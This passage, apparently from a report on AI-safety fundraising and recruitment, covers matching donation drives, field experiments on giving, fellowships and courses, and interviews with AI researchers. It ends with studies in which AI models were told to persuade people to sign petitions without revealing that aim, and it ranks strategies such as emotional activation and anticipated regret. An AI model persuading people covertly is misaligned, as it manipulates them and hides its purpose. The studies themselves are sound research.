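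*2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) shows that the largest gifts had grown. One donor gave $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier that year, and another mailed a cheque for $20,000. If both gifts counted toward the match, two people supplied more than a third of the $115,000. A reader noticed that the first donor's gift had earned 27 karma points, while a $250 gift had earned 13 and a $20 gift with a joke had earned 9. Someone replied that this might be the best arrangement, and that if karma affects whether people give but not how much, readers should simply upvote every gift.

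One sceptic thought these announcements looked like self-aggrandisement and asked whether they encouraged anybody. A donor replied that they had been influenced "both to donate and to donate more". Another had wanted to overtake Tallinn on the list of top donors, to prove that a middle-class person could do better than the rich, but had dropped a couple of places. Both donors' comments are the opposite of the public objections Yudkowsky described in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*. But readers who felt put off had little reason to say so in a thread full of donors.

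At least one exchange could have discouraged someone from giving. In the Tallinn-Evans thread, a reader said they had given "a small amount of money". Another asked whether it made sense to give the institute anything other than nothing or one's whole charity budget, since many LessWrong users believed in giving it all to the single best charity. A third said they were uncomfortable seeing someone who had just donated get a reply that suggested they were irrational. The donor then said they had never given to any organisation before.

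In late 2012 the institute's supporters could also give to CFAR, the workshop nonprofit, which was holding its own drive. When a reader asked which needed the money more, Luke Muehlhauser of the institute advised people to support whichever excited them more. He thought the two were too close to tell apart, and that people who decide by emotion would give the most to the one that excited them. This was probably good fundraising, but it meant donors sought good feelings ("fuzzies") and good results ("utilons") from the same donation.

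### Eight lives for a dollar

The institute's supporters also cited a very large estimate of the lives that donations could save. In the last talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon gave a back-of-the-envelope calculation of the value of work on AI risk. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event live, reported that her inputs included a 7% risk, which its writer took to be the chance of the world ending, and about 7 billion lives. She told the audience that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", or about eight per dollar.

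The calculation multiplies the number of people alive by the chance that AI kills them and by the share of that chance that a dollar removes. The first two numbers give 490 million expected deaths. To save eight lives per dollar, each $1 million must remove about 1.63% of the risk. At that rate, only $61 million would remove all of it.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk that $1 million removes | Lives saved per dollar |
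|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.63% | 8 |
| 1% | 1.63% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.63% | 23 |
| 7% | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 7% | 0.0001% | 0.0005, or about $2,000 a life |
| 7% | none | 0 |

The result depends mostly on the last input, how much risk a dollar removes. Everyone agrees on how many people are alive. Estimates of the risk vary a great deal, but a reader who thinks 7% is too high might say 1%, and giving would still be a bargain. Nobody knew within a factor of a thousand how much risk a dollar removed, and the amount could even be negative if the work helped somebody build a dangerous AI sooner.

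Two other estimates by LessWrong users show the same thing. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumed a 10% risk and supposed that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would convince 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. The writer got "a little over two" lives per dollar, though the inputs give 21, and was instantly suspicious of the model. Another commenter assumed a 1% risk and supposed that $1 billion, spread over a century, would reduce it by a tenth. The commenter calculated $1,000 a life, but the inputs give about $143, or 0.007 lives per dollar. With the arithmetic corrected, the first estimate is 3,000 times the second. The difference in assumed risk accounts for a factor of 10, and the difference in what the money is assumed to achieve accounts for the remaining factor of 300.

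Economists still face the problem of working out how much an additional donation would reduce the risk. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s catastrophic risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life and concludes that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. He then notes that the argument is incomplete without an answer to "how effective is mitigation?" The danger may justify a huge budget even if a donor can't tell what the next $100 will do.

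Salamon had warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said that the bargain seemed robust. Years later, she wrote on LessWrong that her estimate of what donations achieve was lower, though still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Her defenders objected when a critic presented the figure as lives saved per dollar given to the institute, since she had been estimating the value of work on the problem in general. But according to The New Atlantis, she ended the talk by recommending that people fund AI research and the institute, so listeners could easily have applied the figure to gifts to the institute.

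Readers reacted to the number in different ways. In the summer 2011 thread, one wrote that they would be spending their money on the institute if the claim was true. Another agreed that reducing existential risk was hugely valuable but still felt a twinge of dislike whenever anyone argued this way, and thought the figure would make newcomers demand a lot of evidence. In the earlier thread, a commenter had tried to judge whether $500 could add one in seven billion to the institute's chance of success, and found that they partly thought "why not?" because the number was so tiny.

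Helm and Karnofsky argued about claims like this under the end-of-2011 appeal. Helm complained that GiveWell marked down any charity that looked too effective, and said it would have opposed funding smallpox eradication a century ago. Karnofsky replied that he only wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims. Carl Shulman, whom Helm had cited for the smallpox example, said he had meant only that assuming charities' effectiveness follows a bell curve makes enormous successes practically impossible, yet history contains some. Shulman was right about the bell curve, but that gave donors no evidence that the institute was one of the successes.

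### What field experiments found

Researchers have tested most of these techniques on other causes. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal political nonprofit in the United States. A random third got an ordinary appeal, and the rest got one that offered a match. The offer raised the share who gave from about 1.8% to 2.2% and the money given per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. Offering two or three dollars for each dollar given worked no better than offering one.

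If the Tallinn-Evans match had the same effect, the donors who gave $125,000 would have given about $105,000 without it. The match would then have raised about $20,000 in new gifts, plus whatever part of their own $125,000 Tallinn and Evans would otherwise have kept.

Later results for matching were weaker. Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir (2011), in *Small Matches and Charitable Giving*, wrote to nearly 20,000 previous donors to another charity and found little evidence that a match helped overall. It seemed to encourage active supporters, but had no effect, or a negative one, on people who had stopped giving. For the institute, this suggests a match is better at raising more from people like Rain than at winning back someone who gave once in 2004.

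A large donor may do more good by giving money outright than by using it to match other people's gifts. In *Matched Fundraising*, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011) sent letters to about 14,000 people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera, asking them to support a project for children. Some letters said that an anonymous donor had already given €60,000, and others said that the donor would use the money to match gifts. The average gift was about €74 when the letter mentioned no donor, €132 when it announced the €60,000 lead gift, and €92 when it offered to match each euro. The share of people who gave hardly changed. An earlier study, *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Daniel Rondeau and List, 2008), found that announcing a large gift raised donations but offering a match did not.

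One explanation is that people see a large gift as a sign that somebody with a lot at stake trusts the charity, while a match also lets them feel they can achieve their goal with less of their own money. Programmers on LessWrong may not respond the way operagoers in Munich did. Still, if Tallinn was going to give the money regardless, the Munich result suggests that the institute would have done better to announce his gift than to use it as a match.

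Experimental evidence also supports announcing gifts in public. In *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution* (Jen Shang and Rachel Croson, 2009), people answering donors' calls to a public radio station told some callers how much another member had given. Mentioning $300, the most effective amount, raised the average gift by 12%, or about $13. The effect was clear among new members but not among those renewing. The best amounts were at about the 90th to 95th percentile of past gifts, so someone with $100 to spare might respond better to news of a $500 gift than of a $20,000 one. A review of reviews, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri and colleagues, 2022), also found that making donations more visible tends to increase them.

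Telling donors about evidence that a charity works has had more mixed results. In *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), Karlan and Daniel Wood tested letters to previous donors to Freedom from Hunger, a charity working on poverty. All the letters told the story of one woman the charity had helped, and some also described scientific research on its programmes. Describing the research made no difference to giving overall. Among recent donors, it led those whose last gift had been $100 or more to give more, and those whose last gift had been smaller to give less. The institute's average gift in early 2012 was over $1,400, so its donors may have been the kind who respond well to evidence. But the letters in this experiment cited studies of results, and the institute had no comparable studies to cite.

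Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, tested whether people give more after reading about a single victim than after reading statistics. They paid 121 people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. The researchers told some people about the bias towards single victims before asking them to donate. This lowered the average gift to Rokia to $1.36, but the average gift in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

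This is bad news for a community that spent years teaching its members about scope neglect, because the lesson made people more consistent by making them less generous to the girl. However, later research found little or no identifiable victim effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. For *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 1,004 people and found no difference in giving between those shown Rokia and those shown the statistics. AI safety fundraisers have no identifiable victim to show donors, but this may matter less than the 2007 results suggest.

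### Would the money have come anyway?

In the summer 2011 thread, a commenter doubted "the premise of this game". The offer implied that some twenty regular donors had spare money they would give only if other people gave the same amount. The commenter asked what the donors would otherwise do with the money. If they would have given it to the institute anyway, their gifts didn't really depend on what other people gave.

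One backer answered that they really could keep their $1,100. If the drive reached only 80% of its target, they would give 80% of the money, spend the rest on a party and post "tasteful pictures". They admitted their plan had been somewhat different before they were asked. They also called the plan "totally non-binding", and it covered only about 1% of the $125,000, so it is little evidence of what the other backers would have done.

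A reader of the Tallinn-Evans thread offered a better general defence of matching. Suppose two people would each rather keep a dollar than give it to the institute, but would give it up if the institute got two dollars as a result. Neither will give alone, but each will give if the other does, so a matching offer gets both what they want. The argument is sound for people with these preferences. It doesn't apply to somebody like Evans if he would have given the same amount without a match, as he did with his $7,000 in 2004.

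Even an honest match may not double an individual gift. If donors are going to give $130,000 toward a $125,000 match and one of them withholds $100, the remaining $129,900 still uses up all the matching money, so that donor's gift would have added only $100, not $200. A commenter raised this possibility in the Tallinn-Evans thread, and another later noted that the institute had always filled its matches. Donors had more reason to expect doubling in winter 2012, when the drive was still short of its target near the end, but the institute had already shown that it might move the deadline.

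In a smaller drive, supporters matched one-dollar gifts made through the website Philanthroper. A reader estimated that each dollar given was worth between one and two dollars, since the matchers might pay as promised, then feel they had done their share and give less later. Stephan Meier (2007) found a related problem among ordinary donors in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* University students gave more often to two social funds while an anonymous donor matched their gifts, but less often after the match ended, and the net effect on participation was negative.

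Donors can also change when they give. In the Tallinn-Evans thread, one donor regretted making their annual donation a few days too early and promised to make the next year's before the match ended, and did. Their gift of at least $1,000 helped fill the progress bar, but the institute may only have received it early. Another donor resolved to always check whether a matching drive was about to start before giving again.

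This is why the institute's totals can't show that the matches caused the gifts. The announcements of the matched drives also give only the amount that backers matched, which leaves out any money above the limit. The winter drive with no announced match brought in about $2,554 a day over 56 days, and the matched drive a year later brought in about $2,556 a day over 45 days. These similar rates don't show that the match had no effect, because the earlier drive had a lower target and ran a month late, the later one competed with CFAR's drive, and a couple of large cheques could have changed either result.

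Later years are also hard to compare. In the 2012 thread, a commenter argued that the institute would gain nothing by offering more than one dollar for each dollar given, because the matching money would run out after fewer gifts. In late 2013 MIRI offered a three-for-one match to new donors of $5,000 or more, and with over three weeks left the drive had reached almost $232,000 of its $250,000 maximum. The commenter admitted being wrong. But MIRI also had more supporters by then, and the number kept growing. Its summer 2015 drive raised $631,957 from 263 people, as Soares (2015) reports in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, and two years later it used up a $300,000 match, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017).

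The institute could have tested the match by mentioning it to a random half of its supporters, but it probably had too few donors for this to work. With 101 donors, as in the winter of 2011–12, each half would contain about 50. If the match increased the number of donors by 22%, as it did for Karlan and List, the halves would have about 50 and 61 donors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. The dollar totals would be even less reliable, since a single cheque for $20,000 would determine which half gave more.

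## How were volunteers and researchers recruited, and what do they say moved them?

In 2004, the Singularity Institute's volunteers met only in a weekly online chat. In June 2009, the institute began its Visiting Fellows programme, which brought some of its supporters to the San Francisco Bay Area to live and work with its staff as volunteers. That first summer, 15 LessWrong readers shared a big house in Santa Clara.

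### A summer at the institute

In late 2009, Anna Salamon invited more people in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The institute covered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but paid no wage. Stays lasted from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). Applicants emailed a CV and a few sentences about why they were interested. Fellows wrote about decision theory, drafted academic papers on AI risk, improved the LessWrong wiki, and worked on The Uncertain Future, a website that calculated what followed from the probabilities visitors gave for various events.

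Readers of the 2004 bulletin had to choose a task and do it alone, whereas fellows had colleagues nearby and could ask someone what needed doing. Free room and board made the fellowship affordable for students, but people with rent to pay or children to look after could rarely leave for three months without a wage.

Salamon also tried to reach capable people who doubted their ability, because she knew of some who had never contacted the institute for that reason. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote. She told readers to apply and leave any rejection to the institute, since glancing at an extra application took little effort.

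The institute had caused some of this timidity. Around 2002 Yudkowsky had written a web page, "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", which warned that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough for the job. One reader commented under Salamon's post that the page made it seem as if the institute had no use for anyone except programmers and donors. This had discouraged the reader from applying for some time, but they had now done so. Others said they had got the same impression. Yudkowsky agreed that the page needed updating, and said Salamon could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

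One of the first fellows, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of holiday at the house. They had worried about not being talented enough, but worked on the Singularity Summit website and on papers with Carl Shulman. By the time of Salamon's post, they were back in California and seemed to have found a programming job, partly to earn money to donate and partly to live close enough to keep helping. They wrote, "My own biggest regret is that I kept lurking for so long."

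An 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school said they had read many essays and watched many videos about existential risk, but "the seriousness just never really hit my brain", and they had never realised that people were working on the problem. Another argument about AI would probably have had little effect on them. Salamon asked them to email her, because she had found that people choose better ways to help when they talk their plans over with others. A summer intern who had returned as a volunteer said that talking to people immersed in these ideas was much more motivating than following them online.

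These accounts come from a recruitment thread, where people who had enjoyed the programme had the most reason to comment. The thread also shows how easily the institute could miss a willing applicant. Nineteen people had emailed when one of them asked whether their message had arrived. They had spent a fair bit of time writing it and overcoming their diffidence, but the institute's spam filter had caught it. Salamon found it because they asked, whereas a shyer applicant might have taken the silence as a no.

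When the institute advertised again in May 2010, readers commented "email sent" and others upvoted them. One reader recalled Yudkowsky's complaint that people on the internet speak up only when they disagree, and another then went back and upvoted every such comment. This took little effort and could show hesitant readers that others were applying, though nobody knows whether it brought in any applications. The post also argued that so few people were working on the problem that "it's actually plausible that you can tip the balance". One commenter asked why anyone should believe that the institute could influence the distant future. After reading its introductory material, they withdrew some objections but still doubted that the problem was urgent.

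### Do the work, or pay for it

People who couldn't do the research themselves could earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a good part of the income. Yudkowsky had endorsed a demanding version of this in his answer about Wall Street, and the Swedish developer chose a mild one. Salamon's advice to the 18-year-old left both routes open. She suggested learning mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, because they teach useful habits of thought, and noted that programming also makes money.

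80,000 Hours, a nonprofit founded in Oxford in 2011 and named after the number of hours in a typical career, advises people on choices like this. It first became known for arguing that a banker who gives away much of their salary may do more good than a charity worker, because the donations can pay for several charity workers. By 2015 it was telling most people to look for useful work instead.

Which option is better depends largely on whether organisations are shorter of money or of people. In 2002, a programmer who gave $24,000 a year could have paid for Yudkowsky's whole fellowship. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that her team at the funder Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly to projects that recruit and train people to work on AI risk. The programmer's $24,000 would be about 1/6,000 of that. Yudkowsky argued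 in 2000 that an extra donation does less in a well-funded cause, and the same argument now counts against earning to give for AI safety.

Plenty of people were willing to act, but most of them wanted the same few roles. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes an AI policy fellowship that drew thousands of applications in one round. The organisation behind it was also hiring someone to help run the fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people.

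The rationality camps were a less direct way to recruit. By 2011 the institute was running training camps of the kind Brandon Reinhart had pledged money to, and CFAR, the workshop nonprofit, later took over this work. Participants in a CFAR workshop lived together for about four days and practised techniques for reasoning and carrying out their plans. Organisers hoped that people who reasoned better would choose more important problems, and that some would choose AI. CFAR and MIRI later recruited more directly, through joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists and a summer programme for possible researchers. Teenagers could go to ESPR, a European summer camp on rationality.

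Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, went to ESPR at 17 or 18. He told Bergal that he had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong through it. The camp gave him ideas about ambition and some friends in the community, but he still expected to work in finance. In his second year at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he could try AI safety without being sure he wanted to do it for life. The adviser also put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to approach. After graduating he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead did a year of AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic.

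About seven years passed between the novel and Nanda's first internship. The novel, the camp, the student group at Cambridge and the careers call could each be credited with recruiting him, but crediting all four would count one researcher as four successes.

### What people in the field credit

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tried to divide up this credit in a survey in autumn 2020. Its staff and advisers chose 242 people who worked, or might work, on risks such as advanced AI and engineered pandemics, and whose careers they thought especially valuable, so the sample was not random. As a guide, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organisation to keep that person from being shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy paid people $200 each to fill in a questionnaire that probably took about three hours,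 and 217 completed it.

The questionnaire asked people what had most increased their "expected positive impact on the world" since they were teenagers, compared with people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates. They then chose the four most important items from their lists. According to Open Philanthropy, they gave 867 answers. Between 45% and 50% of these clearly had to do with effective altruism or the communities around it. The rest included supportive families and natural open-mindedness.

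Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that organisations received about 40% of the credit in answers that named a particular organisation, person, piece of writing or group. Conversations with specific people received about 30%, writing about 15%, and meetup groups and forums about 10%. Still, a few authors did as well as whole organisations. The works of Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the ethicist Peter Singer were among the most important influences on every measure the survey used. CFAR and LessWrong did well on some measures and less well on others.

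According to Open Philanthropy, personal contact played a part in how 36% of the 217 respondents first encountered these ideas, but no one person had introduced more than two respondents. Friends seem to recruit many people in total, but only one or two each. The typical respondent first heard of the ideas at 20, then took two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them, so the Swedish developer's years of lurking were apparently quite normal.

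Broader surveys of effective altruists, many of whom have nothing to do with AI, also find that personal contact is important. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports that 16.3% of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours. In 2024 the figures were 17.9% and 15.8%. The share introduced by LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to below 10% by 2024.

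Respondents to the 2024 survey could also tick any number of items on a list as important for getting involved. The most common choice was 80,000 Hours, ticked by 59% of all respondents, or 53% after excluding the nearly one-fifth it had referred to the survey. About 61% of highly engaged respondents ticked personal contact with other effective altruists, compared with 27% of the less engaged. Such contact may have drawn people in, but deeply involved people also make more friends in the movement, so the difference doesn't show how much the contact contributed to their involvement.

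Coefficient Giving repeated its own survey in 2023 with 329 people. When asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, 25% mentioned a university group, 20% mentioned 80,000 Hours, 12% mentioned effective altruism conferences and 11% mentioned Yudkowsky's writing. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal warns that the survey reached some respondents through those same organisations, and that people may have thought of the funder's projects because the funder was asking.

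The 2020 survey suggests how strong that second effect can be. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. Its staff suggested mostly ignoring the high ranking, because Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer and some people may have been crediting it for projects it had paid for.

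People also aren't very good at remembering what influenced them. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, looked closely at 50 of the questionnaires and found that about 20% of those respondents had contradicted themselves. They listed an organisation, a piece of writing or a forum among the four most important factors in their lives, then later ranked it below another one that they had left off that list. Since people's accounts can change within one questionnaire, it is risky to rely on what they say about a book they read ten years ago.

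More seriously, the survey missed most of the people whom recruitment failed to bring in. Rose acknowledges that it is mainly "data about success stories". If an essay brought ten people into the field and drove away fifty others who would have joined, a survey of the field would find only the ten. The page about seed AI programmers may have had a similar effect, since the readers who complained about it in 2009 had stayed long enough to comment. In the 2020 survey, influences linked to the rationality community tended to draw more negative reactions than others, even from people who had stayed.

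### How many would have come anyway?

80,000 Hours has changed how it measures its success several times. It began by counting "significant plan changes", meaning people who said its advice had changed their career plans and who expected to do more good as a result. A student who switched courses could count for as much as someone who started an important organisation, so 80,000 Hours began to weight each change by its expected impact. Later it tried to estimate how many years of valuable work it had added. Each revision brought the total closer to what 80,000 Hours wanted to measure, but made it depend more on staff guesses about other people's careers.

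Introductory courses on AI safety now reach far more people than the Visiting Fellows programme did, and they raise the same difficulty. BlueDot Impact, which runs the best known of them, followed up 342 people who took its 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It judged from their applications that 18 had already been working on AI safety. By early 2024, after surveying the alumni and looking them up online, it counted 123 working on it more or less full-time.

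BlueDot estimated, from their survey answers and the plans in their applications, that only 20 of the 123 would not have been in the field without the course. It thought the course had helped the other 85 of the 105 extra people to have an impact sooner. By these figures, about four-fifths of the increase would have happened anyway. People who apply for an alignment course are usually interested in alignment already, and ChatGPT came out between the two counts, which must have helped. Even the figure of 20 depends partly on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. They may have overstated the course's effect because they enjoyed it, or understated it because they were too proud to admit how much they needed it.

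80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for all of BlueDot's courses. It says they have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, they produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, which is impressive for a team of seven. But the 10% is an assumption. At 1% the figure would be about ten careers, and at the 16% implied by BlueDot's estimate for 2022, about 160. 80,000 Hours also says that just over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025. Unless the field has grown very quickly since then, or the two counts define the work differently, nearly everyone in it has taken a BlueDot course, and many of them were probably already entering the field when they did.

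BlueDot Impact now advertises more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. That figure is a good reason to think that its graduates do well, but it includes any who would have got the same job without the course. AIS Collab, which runs an introductory programme in Germany, reports that about half of its participants stayed engaged throughout and about a quarter planned a long-term career in AI safety. The career figure measures intentions and is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants had the same plan on the first day.

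The problem is worse for programmes that choose their participants carefully. MATS, a research fellowship that trains people to work on AI safety, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the answers, warns that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critic of such evaluations cites another MATS figure, that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The critic argues that people this motivated were the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be reporting the effect of its selection as the effect of its training.

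This suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% is weak evidence for it, since someone might be willing to work unpaid because they see no other way into the field. The figure also suggests that many of the other alumni did need the money. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was given a copy of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, and began doing safety research on the side in 2022, when he received a personal grant. He told Bergal that he had worried whether the work was financially responsible, and that after the grant "there was no excuse anymore". He also said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, which gave him the time to develop its research agenda and find its first staff.

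Bergal has the impression that people often read about the problem online in a detached way for a while, then seriously consider changing careers because of a programme or event, especially one held in person. This matches what the fellows said in 2009. But it describes people who were already interested, so it isn't evidence about what happens to those who were not.

### Ninety-seven conversations

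In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. These interviews are the closest thing to a direct test of whether explaining AI risk leads people to act, because Gates chose nearly all of the researchers without regard to their views on AI risk and contacted them again months later. Ninety-two had submitted papers to one of two major AI conferences, and the other five were recommended to Gates. Gates recruited people by unsolicited email, offered to pay them, and didn't mention AI safety in the invitation.

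Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs, and then gave the researcher two arguments that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous. The first was that they will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid.

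On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers a few yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said yes to "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", and 12 (15%) said yes to "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?"

This is a surprisingly good result for a single conversation with a stranger. It would be more informative with a comparison group who had talked to Gates about something else. Participants who had been paid by Gates and enjoyed the conversation may have wanted to say that it mattered, and a "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to starting a research project. The sample was also unusually friendly. Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference researchers usually replied to such invitations, and that those who did tended to be sociable, helpful or in need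 of the money. At a 5% reply rate, filling 92 interviews would take about 1,840 emails, or roughly 150 for each person who later reported doing something new.

The answers also let readers check whether the researchers who agreed with Gates were the ones who acted. The table compares those who accepted an argument with everyone else who replied, including a few who gave no clear answer.

| Said in the interview | Replied later | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
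|---|---|---|---|
| AI will fail to do what designers intended: valid | 47 | 21 (45%) | 9 (19%) |
| Everyone else | 35 | 21 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| AI will resist being shut off: valid | 46 | 25 (54%) | 5 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 36 | 17 (47%) | 7 (19%) |
| Both arguments valid | 30 | 14 (47%) | 5 (17%) |
| Everyone else | 52 | 28 (54%) | 7 (13%) |

Agreement hardly predicted action. People who accepted the first argument were more likely to report doing something new, and people who accepted the second were less likely. Only 12 people acted, so both differences could easily be due to chance. The column on beliefs is just as hard to interpret, because the question didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved. People who rejected the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect, perhaps because they found the discussion interesting or because it made them surer that they were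 right.

Whether the interview had changed researchers' minds was a better predictor of a lasting effect. Of the 58 researchers with an answer on this, 24 (41%) said it had changed their mind about something, and they were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*). None of those who said no later reported a new action. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so the true share who did was probably below 41%.

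Gates also discussed with 55 of the researchers whether they would work on AI alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Eleven of the 13 answered the later email, and none had done anything new. The 12 people who reported new actions had all either turned the idea down or given no answer on it. If interested researchers had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, a group of 11 would produce no actions about one time in six, so this result doesn't show that interest is useless for predicting who will act. But it doesn't support the idea that recruiters can identify future recruits by asking who is interested.

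Almost all of the 13 researchers said they would first need to learn more, have a more specific research question, or have some incentive. Gates concluded that researchers want concrete projects close to their current work, which they could take on without starting a new career. Many others assumed that governments, leading AI companies or society would deal with the problem. Diffusion of responsibility explains these researchers' inaction fairly well, though it is a poor explanation for why supporters gave nothing in 2004.

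## When persuasion changes attitudes, does behaviour follow?

Only 12 of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed reported doing anything new, too few to show whether those Gates convinced were more likely to act. Experiments on other causes have tested thousands of people at a time, and several measured both people's attitudes and their behaviour afterwards.

### Seven minutes with an AI model

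Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI models can persuade people not only to agree but also to act. They ran two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults in total. Each participant first rated their support for one of eight real petitions and for the organisation behind it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then had a typed conversation with an AI model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth were in a control group and chatted with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The average conversation took seven minutes.

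Everyone could then sign the petition. To do so, they had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only people who finished. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petition also rose, but only by 0.15 standard deviations in the second study, which is small by the usual convention.

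The first study measured three other actions. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate some of it to the organisation. After a persuasive conversation, they gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 8p. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times to raise 3p a click, and they made 2.3 more clicks than the control group, partly because of a single petition on child poverty. They could then leave the money they had raised with the organisation or switch it to GiveWell, and persuaded participants were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it. The effects were large for signing and for leaving the money where it was, which took almost no money or effort, and much smaller for actions that took more of either. However, a share of people and a share of a bonus are not quite comparable.

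The control group did not discuss the petition, so part of the effect may come from thinking about a petition for seven minutes, or from being asked to sign, rather than from anything persuasive the model wrote.

### Facts changed minds, but other approaches got more signatures

Behaviour followed attitudes in the sense that support and signing both rose on average. But if people signed because the model had changed their minds, the versions of the conversation that raised support the most should also have produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first study, which combined five AI models with three kinds of instructions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

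This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the studies compared so few versions. To be statistically significant, the correlation needed to reach about 0.71 with eight strategies and about 0.51 with 15 versions. The study with eight strategies would probably have missed a correlation of 0.57, which is what Webb and Sheeran found between changes in intention and changes in behaviour.

The results for factual information are more convincing. In both studies, versions that people said taught them more also raised support more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but they were no better at getting signatures. In the first study, instructing the model to use facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. Signing rose by about 12 points with that instruction and 13 without it.

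The second study compared facts about the issue with seven other strategies, all taken from earlier research on persuasion.

| Strategy | What the AI model tried to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an intention, then a pledge | +20.6 |
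| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show how one person's action leads to measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Present facts, evidence and expert findings | +16.2 |

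Even the least effective strategy for getting signatures did well. Seven minutes spent on facts about the issue are not wasted, but an advocate could probably get a few more signatures with a different strategy. The choice of strategy mattered much more for attitudes, with effects on support ranging from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

An implementation intention is an "if-then" plan, such as "If I have been paid on Friday, then I will open the donation page and give £20." It ties the action to a moment the person will notice, so that they don't have to remember it or decide again. Such plans are meant to help inclined abstainers, people who intend to act but never do. But the petition page opened a few minutes after the conversation, so people had hardly any time to forget. The 21.2 points are therefore poor evidence of how well such plans work for something people have to do a month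 later.

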